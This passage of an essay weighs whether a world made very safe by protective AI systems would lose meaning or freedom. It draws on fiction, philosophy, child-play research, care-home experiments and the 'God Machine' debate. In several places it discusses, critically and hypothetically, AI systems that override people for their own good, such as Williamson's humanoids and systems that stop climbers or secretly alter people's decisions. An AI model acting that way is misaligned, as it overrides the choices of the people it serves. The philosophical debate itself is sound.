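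In Roger Williams's *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, published online in 2002, a computer that obeys Asimov's laws learns to control matter and makes death impossible. Some bored immortals arrange violent deaths for themselves, and the computer then revives them. The endless lives follow from the First Law and the computer's unlimited power, but the boredom is Williams's addition. The novel also shows that protection can grow stronger without adding prohibitions, since a machine that can undo any injury has little reason to forbid knives. "With Folded Hands" can leave the opposite impression.

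### What fiction can and cannot establish

A single coherent story can refute a general claim. Anyone who thinks a machine ordered to protect people could never hurt them has to explain what would stop it from acting like the humanoids. Sheckley's story shows that a definition of murder can sound sensible and still apply to surgeons. Neither conclusion depends on how probable the story is, just as a programmer can fix a bug without knowing how often it will occur.

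Readers can also find hidden assumptions in these stories by asking what else the writer needed to produce the outcome. Williamson needed a brain that nobody could switch off, and Lem needed a treatment that removed courage along with cruelty. Both are specific features for engineers to avoid.

Fiction can't show how likely such outcomes are. Kobiela notes that a reliable prediction would require laws connecting the characteristics of individuals with the structure of their society. Nobody has such laws, so novelists use their imagination, often with a conclusion already in mind. In *An Interview with Jack Williamson* (McCaffery, 1991), Williamson said he had worked from the theme that a perfect machine would be perfectly destructive. He traced the story's emotional force to his early childhood on a remote Mexican ranch, where his mother was so afraid of the surroundings that she kept him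 in his crib too long. This may explain why the story is so moving, but it gives no reason to expect real robots to behave like the ones in it.

The number of gloomy stories is poor evidence too. A story in which a machine prevents accidents and everyone lives happily would be dull, so few writers would write it. The stories aren't independent either, since Williams borrowed Asimov's laws of robotics.

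Detail makes a story more convincing but less likely to come true. The ending of "With Folded Hands" requires at least five things: an order that sets no limit on caution, robots that can do every job, a single controller, no way to change its orders, and the power to defeat all resistance. If each had an independent, even chance, the chance of all five would be about 3 per cent. These odds are invented, and machines could come to rule permanently in other ways, so the true risk could be higher or lower.

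A story also cannot settle whether the people in it are well off. Williamson continued his original story in *The Humanoids* (1949), which ends with the hero cured of his wish to resist. Williamson meant the ending as a tragedy, told from the viewpoint of people brainwashed into thinking they were happy. Kirkus Reviews found the novel more hopeful than the original story. Williamson told McCaffery that he had seen reviews from about fifty newspapers and that no two reviewers interpreted the ending the same way.

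## Whether a life without danger loses meaning

People who think a very safe world would lack meaning tend to give one of three reasons. Some goods, such as courage, may be impossible unless people can lose something. People may need danger to feel alive. Or they may need difficulty, because nobody is proud of what comes easily. Writers often treat these reasons as one, but a protective system could remove danger without removing difficulty or loss. A climber on a well-anchored rope has a hard task and almost no chance of dying. Someone on a roller coaster feels in danger but faces little. A man who proposes marriage risks a serious loss, and a system that prevents accidents, violence and disease would not protect him from it.

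### Courage among people who cannot die

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum argued in *The Therapy of Desire* (1994) that people who couldn't die would lose many of the virtues. Fischer (1999), in *Contribution on Martha Nussbaum's The Therapy of Desire*, quotes the main passages. Her argument about courage is roughly this:

1. Courage is a certain way of acting and reacting in the face of death.
2. Immortal beings never face death.
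3. So immortal beings can't be courageous.

Her examples are the gods of Greek myth, who she says have at most a "pale simulacrum" of courage in the way they face pain. She thinks moderation would also suffer, because it restrains appetites that can lead to illness and death. Justice would become less serious, since it concerns how to share food and other things people need to live. If children could survive without parents, even family ties would become optional and playful, as they are among Homer's gods.

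Fischer objects that the definition of courage is too narrow, because people can also show courage when they risk terrible pain, disfigurement, financial ruin or separation from those they love. First Things' *Moral Luck and the Fragility of the Good Life* quotes an earlier passage in which Nussbaum herself ties courage to a risk of death "or of serious damage", which an immortal might still face. Fischer adds that parents would still have to protect their children from injury and distress, and that a fair distribution of resources would still decide who had a decent standard of living. According to Ferrero's *Agency, Scarcity, and Mortality* (2015), Nussbaum later recanted.

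A more modest version of her argument is harder to answer. Bierson points out in *And All Shall Be Changed* that a god, like a person who never meets danger, could have a courageous character without ever needing to use it. But the god would have little reason to care about courage, just as Bierson doesn't care that he couldn't hunt with a spear. People in safe countries still need courage to risk their reputations or careers, though less than soldiers do. Courage therefore matters a little less with every improvement in safety, whether that is fewer car crashes or the end of death.

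If courage mattered less in a safer world, that wouldn't obviously be a loss. The ability to fight fires also matters less when there are fewer fires, and nobody wants more fires for that reason. Bierson considers a similar comparison but rejects it, because Christians expect the virtues to keep their value in a world without death. His own solution is that people need the virtues in order to enjoy perfect conditions. He also notes that something can depend on circumstances and still be worth having for its own sake. Bach's concertos would be worthless if nobody could hear, but people don't value them only as a means to something else. If courage is like that, a safer world would have less of something good, but also fewer people who needed rescuing.

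### Whether a valuable life has to end

Samuel Scheffler made a broader argument in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013). The philosopher John Danaher, writing for IEET, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, sets it out in steps that come to this:

1. Much of what is central to human life, including what people value, assumes that life will end or is always under threat.
2. A life that could not end would have neither feature.
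3. So it would lose much of what is central to human life.
4. It is doubtful that an existence without those things would still be human.
5. So the idea of an immortal human life may make no sense.

The argument depends mostly on its first premise, for which Scheffler gives three reasons. The philosopher Niko Kolodny replied in the same volume, and an unsigned blog summary, *Kolodny, Niko* (2014), lists his answers.

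| Scheffler's reason | Kolodny's reply |
|---|---|
| What counts as an achievement depends on the stage of life, as learning to read does for a child | A life could have an infinite number of stages |
| Ideas such as loss, injury, danger and safety get much of their meaning from the fact that people die | Immortals could still face loss and injury, perhaps worse than ours |
| People have to set priorities because time is short | Time isn't the only thing that can be scarce |

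Kolodny thinks Scheffler has shown, at best, that immortals might not have human values. He adds that people can wish for something incoherent, and that someone who doesn't want to live for ever can still, at every age, want to live a bit longer.

Ferrero develops the reply about scarcity by arguing that people deliberate, set priorities and feel regret because opportunities disappear, and that a limited lifespan is only one cause of this. Someone who will never die can still suffer pain, disappointment and the loss of other people's respect. Choosing one path would still often close another for good. A mother who misses her daughter's seventh birthday can't attend it later, however many centuries they both have left.

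A short life doesn't guarantee scarcity either. If someone had only a few options, could return to any of them and had time to try them all, they would miss no opportunities worth having by dying at 80. Another worry is that every opportunity would eventually recur in an infinite life. Ferrero replies that the paths open to a person could keep branching forever, but he offers this as a conjecture.

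These lives would be long but finite, so it is much easier to believe that time would still be scarce than it would be if they were endless. Someone who met a new person every day for 1,400 years would meet about 511,000 people, or 0.006 per cent of those now alive.

Danaher also points out that Scheffler's argument is about a life that *cannot* end. If medicine treated ageing, people could still die in accidents, and if ageing continued, everyone would die of it. The argument doesn't directly apply to either case. Danaher thinks part of it still applies, because fewer threats would change what people mean by safety and loss, and longer lives would rearrange the stages of life. People would give up some familiar values for others they can't yet judge, which is a reason for caution but doesn't show that life would be worthless.

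Another part of Scheffler's book supports protection. He asks readers to imagine that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty years after their own generation dies. He expects that most would lose confidence in the point of what they do, and concludes that people depend more on humanity's survival than on their own. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Death and the Afterlife* reports the philosopher Susan Wolf's reply that there would still be time to create beauty and help one another. If Scheffler is right, a system that prevented wars and pandemics would protect something people need in order to value anything.

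Some goods seem to require the possibility of loss, but the loss doesn't have to be death or injury. In a world without accidents, a marriage could still fail, a business could go bankrupt and a scientist could spend thirty years on a theory that turned out to be wrong. These losses would disappear only if the AI systems also tried to prevent unhappiness, as Williamson's humanoids do.

### Danger and feeling alive

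In his essay "What Makes a Life Significant" (1899), the psychologist and philosopher William James described a week at Chautauqua, a very safe lakeside resort in New York State that offered lectures, concerts and sport. It had no poverty, drunkenness, crime or police. James enjoyed his stay but was surprised to feel relieved when he left. He found the place too tame and decided that it lacked "precipitousness", the intensity of a dangerous struggle whose outcome is uncertain.

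The essay goes on to describe how, from a train soon afterwards, he saw a man working high up on an iron building frame and realized that labourers face danger every day without being called heroes. He then argued that hardship isn't enough either, and concluded that a significant life combines an ideal with the courage and endurance to pursue it. A mathematician who works on one proof for twenty years seems to qualify, even if she is never in physical danger. In a later essay, "The Moral Equivalent of War" (1910), James suggested that young men could get the discipline of army life from hard work in mines and on fishing boats. Some of that work was dangerous, but he was clearly looking for a substitute for war, not arguing that people need it.

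William James's relief at leaving Chautauqua is weak evidence about how residents of a protected society would feel, because he was a visitor with the rest of the world to return to. The astronaut in Lem's *Return from the Stars*, also an outsider, reacts in much the same way to a society that avoids risk. People who grew up in such a society might find the outside world horrifying, especially if they had children.

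The evidence is better on people who seek out danger. In *Edgework* (1990), the sociologist Stephen Lyng drew on several years of observing and interviewing skydivers, partly while working as their pilot. They told him that jumping felt more real than ordinary life. They took pride in staying in control when the situation was close to chaos, and they generally disliked leaving their fate to luck. Lyng thought the attraction came partly from jobs and institutions that gave people little chance to use their skill or control what happened to them.

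If Lyng's explanation is right, better work might satisfy some of the need that skydiving meets. His study can't show that everyone has this need, because he studied people who had chosen to jump, without a comparison group. Most people never skydive, and their lives don't seem to be missing something essential.

If meaning depends on danger, a small amount may be enough. Many skydivers now carry a device that opens the reserve parachute automatically if they are still falling fast near the ground. American skydivers die much less often than they did in the 1970s, yet plenty of people still jump. Jumpers with the device still have to do everything they did before, and it acts only if they fail. Some people might lose interest if the chance of death fell to zero, but nobody has tested this.

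### Children and risky play

Parents and teachers face a small version of the same question when they decide whether children may climb trees. Researchers define *risky play* as thrilling play with some uncertainty and a chance of physical injury. *Risky Outdoor Play and Adventure Education in Nature for Child and Adolescent* describes an early classification with six kinds: play at heights, at speed, with harmful tools, near dangerous elements such as water, rough-and-tumble play, and play where children can get lost.

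In *Adventurous Play as a Mechanism for Reducing Risk for Childhood Anxiety*, Dodd and Lester explain how such play might prevent anxiety. A child halfway up a tree has a racing heart and doesn't know what will happen next. If she copes, she learns that fear passes and that she can deal with uncertainty. A child who never has such experiences may go on avoiding whatever frightens her. The theory is plausible, since therapists also treat phobias by gradual exposure. But there was hardly any direct evidence for it when it was published, and a 2015 review of risky play had found no studies of mental health.

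For *Child's Play*, Dodd, Nesbit and FitzGibbon (2022) surveyed parents of children aged 5 to 11, first 427 volunteers in Northern Ireland and then 1,919 parents chosen to be roughly representative of Great Britain. Parents estimated how long their child played in various places and how adventurously, and answered questions about the child's *internalising problems*, which include anxiety, low mood and trouble with other children.

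| | Northern Ireland | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between adventurous play and internalising problems | −0.19 | −0.06 |
| Plausible range | −0.28 to −0.10 | −0.11 to −0.02 |
| Share of the differences between children that play accounts for | 3.6% | 0.4% |

Children who played more adventurously had slightly fewer problems, but the link was much weaker in the larger and more representative survey. Based on the British figures, a child whose adventurous play was one standard deviation above average would score about 0.2 points lower on a 20-point scale of problems. Children who played more adventurously also had more positive moods in both surveys, with correlations of 0.12 and 0.18.

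Play may not be the cause of even these small effects. Anxious children may avoid climbing trees, or cautious parents may both restrict their children and notice more problems. The links remained after the researchers allowed for parents' distress and several other differences between families, but a survey at one point in time can't establish whether the children's play habits or their problems came first. The parents also answered in April 2020, a few weeks into the first Covid lockdown, and had to remember how their children had played before it.

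A later, broader review, *Outdoor risky play and health-related outcomes in children aged 3–12 years* (Ramsden, Jerebine and colleagues, 2026), found 74 studies, 13 of which measured mental health or wellbeing quantitatively. The four on risky play in general had mostly positive results. Rough-and-tumble play was, overall, associated with poorer mental health, and also with more aggression. Effects were small throughout, and only four of the quantitative studies in the whole review were of high quality.

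The *2025 Position statement on active outdoor play* goes further and says that very safe play spaces may have contributed to the rise in anxiety among young people. That is possible, but correlations this small give it little support, and many other things in children's lives changed over the same period.

The benefit, if it is real, comes from practising with risks that a child can judge. Ramsden and colleagues distinguish these from hazards that a child can't recognise or manage, such as a rotten branch. A protective system could leave the tree and remove the rotten branch. It might also let a child graze her knee but catch her if she was about to break her neck. But a child who knows the system will catch her may not be afraid, and then she may not learn to cope with fear.

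### Why Calhoun's mice are not evidence

Popular articles often cite a mouse experiment by John Calhoun, an American researcher on animal behaviour, as evidence that a society without danger or want destroys itself. In 1968 he put four pairs of mice in a pen called Universe 25, with plenty of food, water and nesting material and no predators. The population grew to about 2,200 in a year and a half. Then the mice stopped raising young successfully, some males withdrew from all contact and did little but groom themselves, and the colony died out. Calhoun reported this in a 1973 paper, "Death Squared".

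The Universe 25 pen was only about 2.6 metres square, and the mice could not leave it. At its peak the colony had more than 300 mice for every square metre of floor, although they could also use the walls and nest boxes. Life was violent for many of them, as mice attacked one another and mothers wounded or abandoned their young. Calhoun himself blamed the excess of animals competing for a limited number of social roles.

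To find out whether safety caused the damage, he would have needed to compare a safe, uncrowded colony with a crowded one that had predators. All the mice descended from eight animals, so inbreeding may also have played a part. We could learn little about meaning from even a perfect experiment on mice, since a mouse can't have a plan for its life that safety might spoil.

### Achievement when machines do everything better

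An activity can be difficult without being dangerous. A game of chess, for example, can exhaust both players. Danger sometimes adds to the difficulty, since a climber without a rope also has to control his fear, but the climb is just as physically demanding with a rope.

A very long life wouldn't make everything easy. Fischer imagines an immortal philosopher trying to publish in a leading journal. The journal could keep rejecting her papers for ever, and if it did accept one, her colleagues may tease her for having managed only one in all that time. An AI system that could write a better paper in a second would threaten her pride more than immortality would. A machine can catch falling climbers without doing their climbing for them, but one that could cure nearly every disease could probably do most other work as well, so AI might begin to protect people and outperform them at about the same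 time.

In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits considered what people would do in a utopia where machines supplied everything they wanted as soon as they thought of it. He defined playing a game as the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer could carry the ball to the hole by hand, but she accepts a rule against that because without the rule there would be no golf. Nobody in Suits's utopia needs to build a house, so someone who builds one because he enjoys carpentry is choosing a slow method over a quick one. Scientists there would be like people who solve a crossword without looking up the answers. Suits concluded that all the activities left in utopia would be games, and that games must therefore be what people should want most.

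The Grasshopper, the hero of Bernard Suits's book of the same name, fears that many people would find life not worth living if they thought it was only a game, and would persuade themselves that somebody really needed the houses they built and the discoveries they made. In "Games and the Good" (2006), the philosopher Thomas Hurka argues that doing something difficult is good in itself, even when the goal is as trivial as getting a ball into a hole, but that an equally difficult activity with a valuable goal is better.

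On Hurka's view, a world without serious problems would still have achievement, but less of the best kind. That would be a real loss, but it is an odd reason to keep the problems. Fighting polio is worthwhile because polio harms people, so it would make no sense for a doctor to hope the disease survives just to keep that work worthwhile.

### How much a helper should leave undone

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky approached the question as a design problem in a series of essays he finished in January 2009. In "High Challenge" he compared life to a video game, which can be too hard or too tedious, but which a "win" button would not improve. He wanted machines to take over dull or crushing work and leave people the work worth doing.

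He also worried that a much more capable helper would make humans minor characters in their own history if it solved every important problem, even if it treated them well. In "Free to Optimize" he suggested that it would be better to live in a world with improved rules than with a powerful being who answers requests. If falls were never fatal, for example, people could learn the rule, plan around it and remain responsible for everything else. A machine that watched each person and quietly arranged a better job or a kinder husband would leave them much less of their lives to direct.

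Yudkowsky strongly opposes death and wasn't arguing that a helper should leave people to die. In "Serious Stories", he leaned towards keeping some milder pain while removing the kind that destroys people, though he wasn't sure this would be right in the long run. The philosopher David Pearce would abolish suffering altogether. He thinks people could be guided by differences between good and very good feelings, so that failure would feel less wonderful than success but never bad. It is hard to say whether that would feel like failure at all.

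Designers would have to decide which things to leave undone. Letting people learn the piano slowly does no harm to anyone who would rather not learn it. But if even 1 per cent of fatal injuries were left unprevented, about 44,000 people would die each year, most of whom had not chosen to risk their lives to make other people's lives more interesting. Even if the helper only sets the rules, somebody has to choose them, so people are less independent of it than the comparison with freezing water suggests.

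### Purpose in a solved world

Many people say that if they didn't have to work, they would exercise, study and spend time with their children. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom asks what would happen if a pill kept people fit, a machine could put knowledge straight into their brains and a robot was better than parents at bringing up children. Most of the practical reasons for these activities would then disappear. He calls this *deep redundancy*, and distinguishes it from *shallow redundancy*, in which people lose only their jobs.

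He doesn't conclude that life would be empty. People could still have intense pleasure and rich experiences, do things for their own sake, and give themselves purposes, as a runner does by entering a marathon. Some purposes would need a particular person. If a woman wants her brother to speak at her wedding, a machine with a better speech can't replace him. Traditions and promises work the same way. A man who has promised his dying father to look after an orchard doesn't keep the promise by leaving the work to a robot.

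One objection is that a purpose somebody invents to fill the time may not be enough. On Wolf's account of meaning, people need to care about something that is also worth caring about. A marathon might pass this test, but a resolution to count every blade of grass in a park would probably fail it, however devoted the counter was. Bostrom's examples of the wedding and the promise do better, since other people give those tasks their importance. They are also scarce in Ferrero's sense, because a sister's wedding happens once. (Whether such tasks could fill a thousand years is another matter.)

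Chess gives a modest reason for optimism. Computers have beaten the best human players for about two decades, and people still study the game for years and care who becomes world champion. But chess players also have families, jobs and other sources of meaning, so their example doesn't show that people could be happy if computers were better than them at everything.

### Whether a preventable disease gives life meaning

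Bostrom's problem would affect people who fight disease as well as those who suffer from it. A malaria researcher might well feel lost if malaria disappeared. But even if malaria gives meaning to the lives of some people who catch it, that is not a good reason to let the disease continue. It would also be a reason to infect people who don't have it, which few people would accept. About 600,000 people a year die of malaria, most of them African children under five, who die too young to find meaning in having had it.

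Some adults say that an illness taught them what mattered or brought their family closer, and there is no reason to doubt them. They made something good out of a misfortune, but that doesn't mean they needed it, or that people who died of the same illness gained anything. Smallpox once gave people many occasions for courage and devotion, but hardly anyone now complains that life has lost its meaning since the last natural case in 1977.

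Bierson notes a related difficulty for the old religious idea that God allows suffering so that people can develop virtue. If courage is valuable only because it helps people bear suffering, then the courage that suffering produces can't justify the suffering. The idea works only if courage is also good for some other reason.

A climber chooses to face danger, whereas a person with malaria does not. She can train for it, turn back when the weather changes or give up climbing altogether. Lyng's skydivers valued this kind of control above all, and a malaria patient has almost none. The climber's danger is also part of an activity she values, while the patient's illness usually is not. So a system that prevented malaria would take away nothing that gives climbing its value. Whether a system may stop the climber for her own good is a separate question about freedom.

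As prevention improved, people would face more of the remaining danger by choice. An adult who refuses a cheap vaccine chooses a risk that his grandparents couldn't avoid. Some people may regret this change. A sailor in 1800 faced storms because everyone who went to sea did, and he could be proud of having come through. His descendant on a ship that can't sink would have to switch off the safety system to face the same danger, and his friends might think him foolish instead of brave. That kind of bravery would probably become rarer, though the sailors who drowned would have thought this a small loss compared with their lives.

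## Freedom to take risks and to do wrong

An AI system that can catch a falling climber could also stop her from climbing. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may use force against a competent adult only to prevent harm to other people. Under this *harm principle*, others may warn the climber or plead with her, but they may not stop her solely for her own good.

A protective system would weaken some of Mill's reasons for not interfering with people for their own good. He thought such interference would often go wrong because people usually know their own circumstances better than officials do. But a system that had monitored a woman's climbing for ten years might estimate her chances better than she can. Mill also believed that people develop judgement only by using it, and that a way of life has value because the person living it chose it, even if another would have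 turned out better. More accurate predictions don't answer these arguments. The system might correctly put the risk of death on the north face at 1 in 2,000, but that figure doesn't determine whether the climb is worth it to her.

### Correcting a choice and overriding it

The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg defended soft paternalism in *Harm to Self* (1986). He would let the state stop the man in Mill's example from crossing a damaged bridge, but only until it was clear that his choice was voluntary. In an earlier essay, "Legal Paternalism" (1971), Feinberg made the same distinction for a patient who asks for a drug that his doctor says will damage his health. Refusing him the drug corrects a mistake if he wrongly thinks it is safe, but overrides his judgement if he believes the doctor and considers the pleasure of taking it worth the damage.

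Feinberg wanted stronger evidence that a person had chosen a risk voluntarily if the danger was more serious or harder to reverse. An AI system that applied this rule might let anyone skateboard after a warning, but make a climber without ropes wait a day and show that she was sober and understood the risk. If medicine treated ageing, she would have centuries to lose, so the same climb would require a much stricter check, which would amount to a ban if almost nobody could pass it.

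The philosopher Sarah Conly thinks the state should sometimes override the choices of even informed adults. In *Against Autonomy* (2013), she argues that people make predictable mistakes in reasoning about how to reach their own goals. A smoker may want to live to see his grandchildren grow up, yet keep smoking even though he knows the risks. Conly would ban cigarettes to help him get what he wants. She sets four conditions for such a law: it must serve people's own long-term aims, it must work, its benefits must outweigh its disadvantages, and it must be the most efficient measure available.

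Her argument is strong for smoking, since most American smokers say they want to quit, but weak for climbing, since a climber who accepts the danger may not be mistaken about her goals. A ban on cigarettes also affects smokers who are content to smoke, because legislators can't easily tell them apart from those who want to quit. An AI system with enough information about each person might restrict only those who were defeating their own aims. But it would have to judge people's aims more accurately than they report them, and it could treat any complaint as further evidence of bias. Someone with an unusual but sincere preference would find it very hard to prove the system wrong.

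### When private risks become public ones

Mill knew that people who harm themselves often hurt others too, as when a man drinks away his wages and leaves his children hungry. He allowed society to step in when there was "a definite risk of damage" to others, but thought it should tolerate more remote possibilities of harm for the sake of freedom. This left people with a lot of freedom in 1859, because nobody could calculate the chance that a particular man's habits would injure a stranger. A system that monitored everyone could calculate it, and a remote possibility would then become a definite risk, even though the man was no more dangerous than before.

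Suppose that 50 million people each do something once a day that has a 1 in 100 million chance of killing somebody else, such as going to work with a slight cough. About 180 people a year would die as a result. On average, one person would have to do this daily for about 270,000 years to cause a death, yet a system that applied the harm principle literally would have a reason to keep everyone with a cough at home. It could also stop the climber, because if she fell she might endanger rescuers or take up a hospital bed that another patient needs.

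The principle therefore needs a threshold. In *Harm to Others* (1984), Feinberg weighed the size and probability of a harm against the value of the activity that causes it. This test would probably let people with coughs go to work, but somebody would have to decide what each activity was worth. The system could instead ignore any single act whose risk is below a fixed level, and accept the 180 deaths. One defence of that rule is that everyone imposes such risks on others and benefits from being free to do so. The defence is weaker for a person with a damaged immune system, who faces much more danger from other people's coughs than they face from hers.

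### Choice in care homes

Care homes are the closest real example of a protective system that acts for people's own good. Staff are present all day, control most of what residents can do, and usually mean well. They also have reason to be too cautious. If a resident breaks her hip on a walk to the shop, her family and the inspectors will ask who let her go, but there may be no inquiry if she spends the year in a chair.

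Robert Perske, an American chaplain who worked with people with intellectual disabilities, criticised overprotecting them in a 1972 article that popularised the phrase "dignity of risk". He had visited Scandinavia, where staff let disabled people travel through cities and work in factories, and concluded that ordinary risks are part of a normal life. He wrote that safety could involve a "dehumanizing indignity". Perske based his moral argument on what he had seen and did not measure whether people were better off.

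In 1976, the psychologists Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin ran the best-known experiment on choice in care homes. The director of a Connecticut nursing home told residents on one floor that they were responsible for their own lives. They could rearrange their furniture, choose which night to see a film, and pick a plant to look after. He told a comparison group on another floor that the staff were responsible for keeping them happy. These residents also got a film and a plant, but staff chose the night and nurses watered the plants.

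| | More responsibility | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Residents | 47 | 44 |
| Improved after three weeks, among those rated | 93% | 21% |
| Died within 18 months | 7 (15%) | 13 (30%) |

The death figures come from a follow-up that Rodin and Langer published in 1977. They first reported the difference as statistically significant, but in a correction the next year they described it as marginal. If the talks had no effect, chance would produce a gap this large roughly one time in ten. The experiment also assigned whole floors instead of individuals, so a kinder nurse on one floor could explain some of the results.

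Richard Schulz tested something similar with 40 residents of a retirement home, split into four groups of ten. Students visited three of the groups for about two months. Residents in the first group chose when the students came and how long they stayed, those in the second were told the times in advance, and those in the third got unannounced visits. The fourth group had no visitors. By the end, residents who chose the times were doing better than those with unannounced visits or none, but no better than those who were only told the times. So the benefit may have come from having something to look forward to.

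Schulz and Barbara Hanusa followed up with the residents between two and three and a half years after the visits ended. They reported in 1978 that the two groups that had benefited had declined sharply in health and enthusiasm for life, while the other two had stayed about the same. Schulz and Hanusa suggested that Langer and Rodin's residents had learnt to see themselves as capable, whereas Schulz's residents had depended on students who then left. If so, giving people control and later taking it away could be worse than never giving it. But the residents lost the students' company at the same time as the control, and with ten people in a group, two or three illnesses could change the result.

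These experiments involved 131 people in two homes, and the choices concerned plants, films and visitors. They give some reason to think that residents benefit from running parts of their own lives. They don't show that residents need to make dangerous choices to get this benefit, so a protective system could perhaps provide it by letting people make every safe choice themselves. Perske would have objected that adults shouldn't have to prove a health benefit before anyone lets them cross a road.

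### A machine that prevents only grave wrongs

Mill's principle allows society to use force against someone who is about to kill, but it leaves open whether society may make him unable to choose murder. In *Moral Enhancement, Freedom and the God Machine*, Savulescu and Persson (2012) imagined a computer that would do this by monitoring everyone's thoughts and altering them within nanoseconds, without anyone noticing. If a man is about to decide to commit murder, torture or rape, the God Machine makes him change his mind or forget the idea. It doesn't intervene to stop petty theft or tax evasion, because its inventors think interfering with freedom is itself bad and can be justified only by preventing a much greater harm.

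The bioethicist John Harris finds the machine horrific. Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, borrows a line from Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God says he made man "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris argues roughly as follows:

1. People act virtuously only if they choose to do good.
2. They can choose to do good only if they are also free to do wrong.
3. So a machine that takes away the freedom to do wrong takes away virtue too.

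Persson and Savulescu (2016), in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, dispute the second step using a kind of example the philosopher Harry Frankfurt introduced in 1969. Suppose a woman has a device in her brain that would force her to decide rightly if she were about to decide wrongly. She considers the reasons and decides rightly on her own, so the device does nothing. She seems to deserve as much praise as anyone else, even though she couldn't have decided otherwise. Most people never come close to murder, so the God Machine would do nothing to them either.

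Harris (2016) replies in *Moral Blindness* that people can lose a freedom they never try to use. If officials secretly cancel a man's passport, he is no longer free to travel, even if he never leaves home. Many seriously ill people keep a lethal dose of painkillers in case life becomes unbearable. Harris thinks that if the machine swapped the painkillers for sugar pills, it would wrong even those who died without trying to take them.

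These cases do show that an unused option can matter. They don't show that a person who does right without the machine's help deserves less praise, which was what Frankfurt's example was about. The passport and the pills also get their value from what people might reasonably do with them. It is much harder to say what someone loses by being unable to torture a child. (The pills raise a different worry, since people disagree about whether suicide is a wrong at all, and someone would have to tell the machine.)

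*Moral Bio-Enhancement, Freedom, Value, And The Parity Principle* offers a more sympathetic reading of Harris, in which people are responsible only if their decisions make a real difference to the world. Under the God Machine, the intended victim lives whatever anyone decides. But this condition for responsibility seems too strict. If a man wears a bulletproof vest, an enemy's decision to shoot him in the chest may make no difference to whether he lives, but the enemy is still to blame for shooting.

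Frankfurt's example works best when the woman doesn't know about the device. Young (2020), in *Objections to the God Machine Thought Experiment*, points out that people who know about the God Machine also know they can't commit grave wrongs, so they can't easily claim credit for not committing them. This may be the best objection to the reply based on Frankfurt's example, but the loss it identifies is small. People rarely expect praise for not committing murder, and they could still earn it for honesty, generosity and patience.

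Harris also objects that nobody could learn from moral mistakes. Persson and Savulescu answer that people could still learn from lesser wrongs, and that what a murderer learns is not worth a victim's life. They quote Ivan in Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*, who asks why anyone should need to know good and evil if a child must suffer for that knowledge.

### Whether moral freedom is good in itself

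The question underlying this dispute is why the freedom to do wrong would be worth having. In *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation* (2013), Douglas compares Harris's view to a traditional explanation of why God allows evil, which holds that the value of the freedom to do evil outweighs the evil people do with it. In *Moral Enhancement and Moral Freedom* (2018), John Danaher doubts that moral freedom is good in itself and suggests it works more like a catalyst, making good acts better and bad acts worse.

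A gift means more if the giver could have kept the money, and a deliberate killing is worse than an accidental one. If freedom makes good acts better and bad acts worse in this way, letting a murderer act freely adds nothing good to the murder. There could still be value in people resisting the temptation to kill. The God Machine could preserve most of that value by intervening only at the last moment, as long as people didn't rely on it to stop them.

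Danaher's view leaves room for another objection, to how the God Machine changes people's minds. In *Better Living Through Chemistry?*, Sparrow contrasts the machine with moral education. A teacher who tells a pupil that cruelty is wrong must be ready to give reasons, and the pupil may answer with better ones. The God Machine changes minds without any such exchange. Blocking an attacker's blow, as the tiny devices do in Lem's *Observation on the Spot*, would at least leave his mind alone, and someone could still argue with him afterwards. Sparrow also argues that the God Machine's power over people would make them unfree even while it did nothing.

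The machine might also have to do more than prevent violence. When Harris asked who would review it, Persson and Savulescu proposed an elected assembly that could decide borderline cases. Some acts, such as torturing innocent people, would be permanently forbidden, and others permanently permitted. If members of the assembly were about to vote to change either list, the machine would alter their decision. This requires a much broader power than preventing acts such as murder or torture. It would also make mistakes in the permanent lists impossible to correct democratically.

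### Laws that people cannot break

Rich (2013), in *Should We Make Crime Impossible?*, uses the term *impossibility structure* for a government measure that makes a crime practically impossible for everyone, not only for people a court has found dangerous. Ordinary criminal law forbids an act but leaves people able to commit it. For example, a camera that photographs drivers who run red lights only makes the offence unwise, while a rule that every car must brake automatically at red lights would make it impossible.

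Rich sees advantages in this. Nobody has to suffer the crime, investigate it or pay about $24,000 a year to imprison the offender. The offender's children keep a parent at home. The police also have fewer occasions to stop innocent people, and a brake that works on every car can't single out drivers of one race.

His list of costs is longer. The measure may block lawful acts that resemble the crime. Frustrated offenders may commit a different crime. The few people skilled enough to evade the lock may face little risk of arrest if the police lose interest in an offence that has become rare. People also have less chance to learn from punishment that the act was wrong.

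In *Neither East Nor West, Is Mid-West Best?*, Brownsword (2006) asks how far a society could rely on technology before its citizens no longer did the right thing for the right reasons. He refers to the prison chaplain in Anthony Burgess's novel *A Clockwork Orange*, who objects when doctors condition a violent young man to feel sick at the thought of violence. A few locks seem unlikely to stop people from acting for the right reasons, since shoppers who can't take a trolley out of the car park still have plenty of chances to be honest. The worry is more serious if machines block nearly every offence.

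Rich thinks the best candidates for perfect prevention are *strict-liability* offences, which don't require a guilty state of mind. Elon University's *Michael Rich publishes op-ed in The New York Times* reports that he considers it too great a threat to freedom of thought for most other crimes. Taking someone else's umbrella, for example, is theft only if the taker knows it isn't his. A machine that prevented theft without preventing honest mistakes would have to find out what people were thinking, whereas one that enforced a speed limit would only need to measure speed.

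**Protest and bad laws.** Breaking the law sometimes does good. A driver may speed to get an injured person to hospital, and protesters may break an unjust law to draw attention to it. When Rosa Parks refused to give up her seat on a segregated bus in Alabama in 1955, her arrest led to a boycott that helped to end bus segregation there. If an automated system had physically enforced the seating rules, she could not have refused.

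Courts also often examine a law because somebody has broken it. In 1961 the US Supreme Court declined to rule on Connecticut's ban on using contraceptives, partly because the state hardly ever enforced it. Estelle Griswold and a doctor then opened a birth-control clinic, the police arrested them, and in 1965 the court struck down the ban for married couples. A machine that withheld contraceptives would have prevented those arrests. Someone denied them could still have sued, perhaps more easily than people challenging a law that was rarely enforced. But there would have been no defendants for the public to sympathise with, or for a prosecutor or jury to let go.

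Perfect enforcement can also get an unpopular law repealed faster. In the 1970s the American government briefly required new cars to have a device that stopped them from starting until the occupants wore seat belts. Drivers were furious, and Congress soon banned the requirement. Public anger is a much less reliable route to repeal when a law burdens a small or disliked minority, because most voters would never notice the enforcement.

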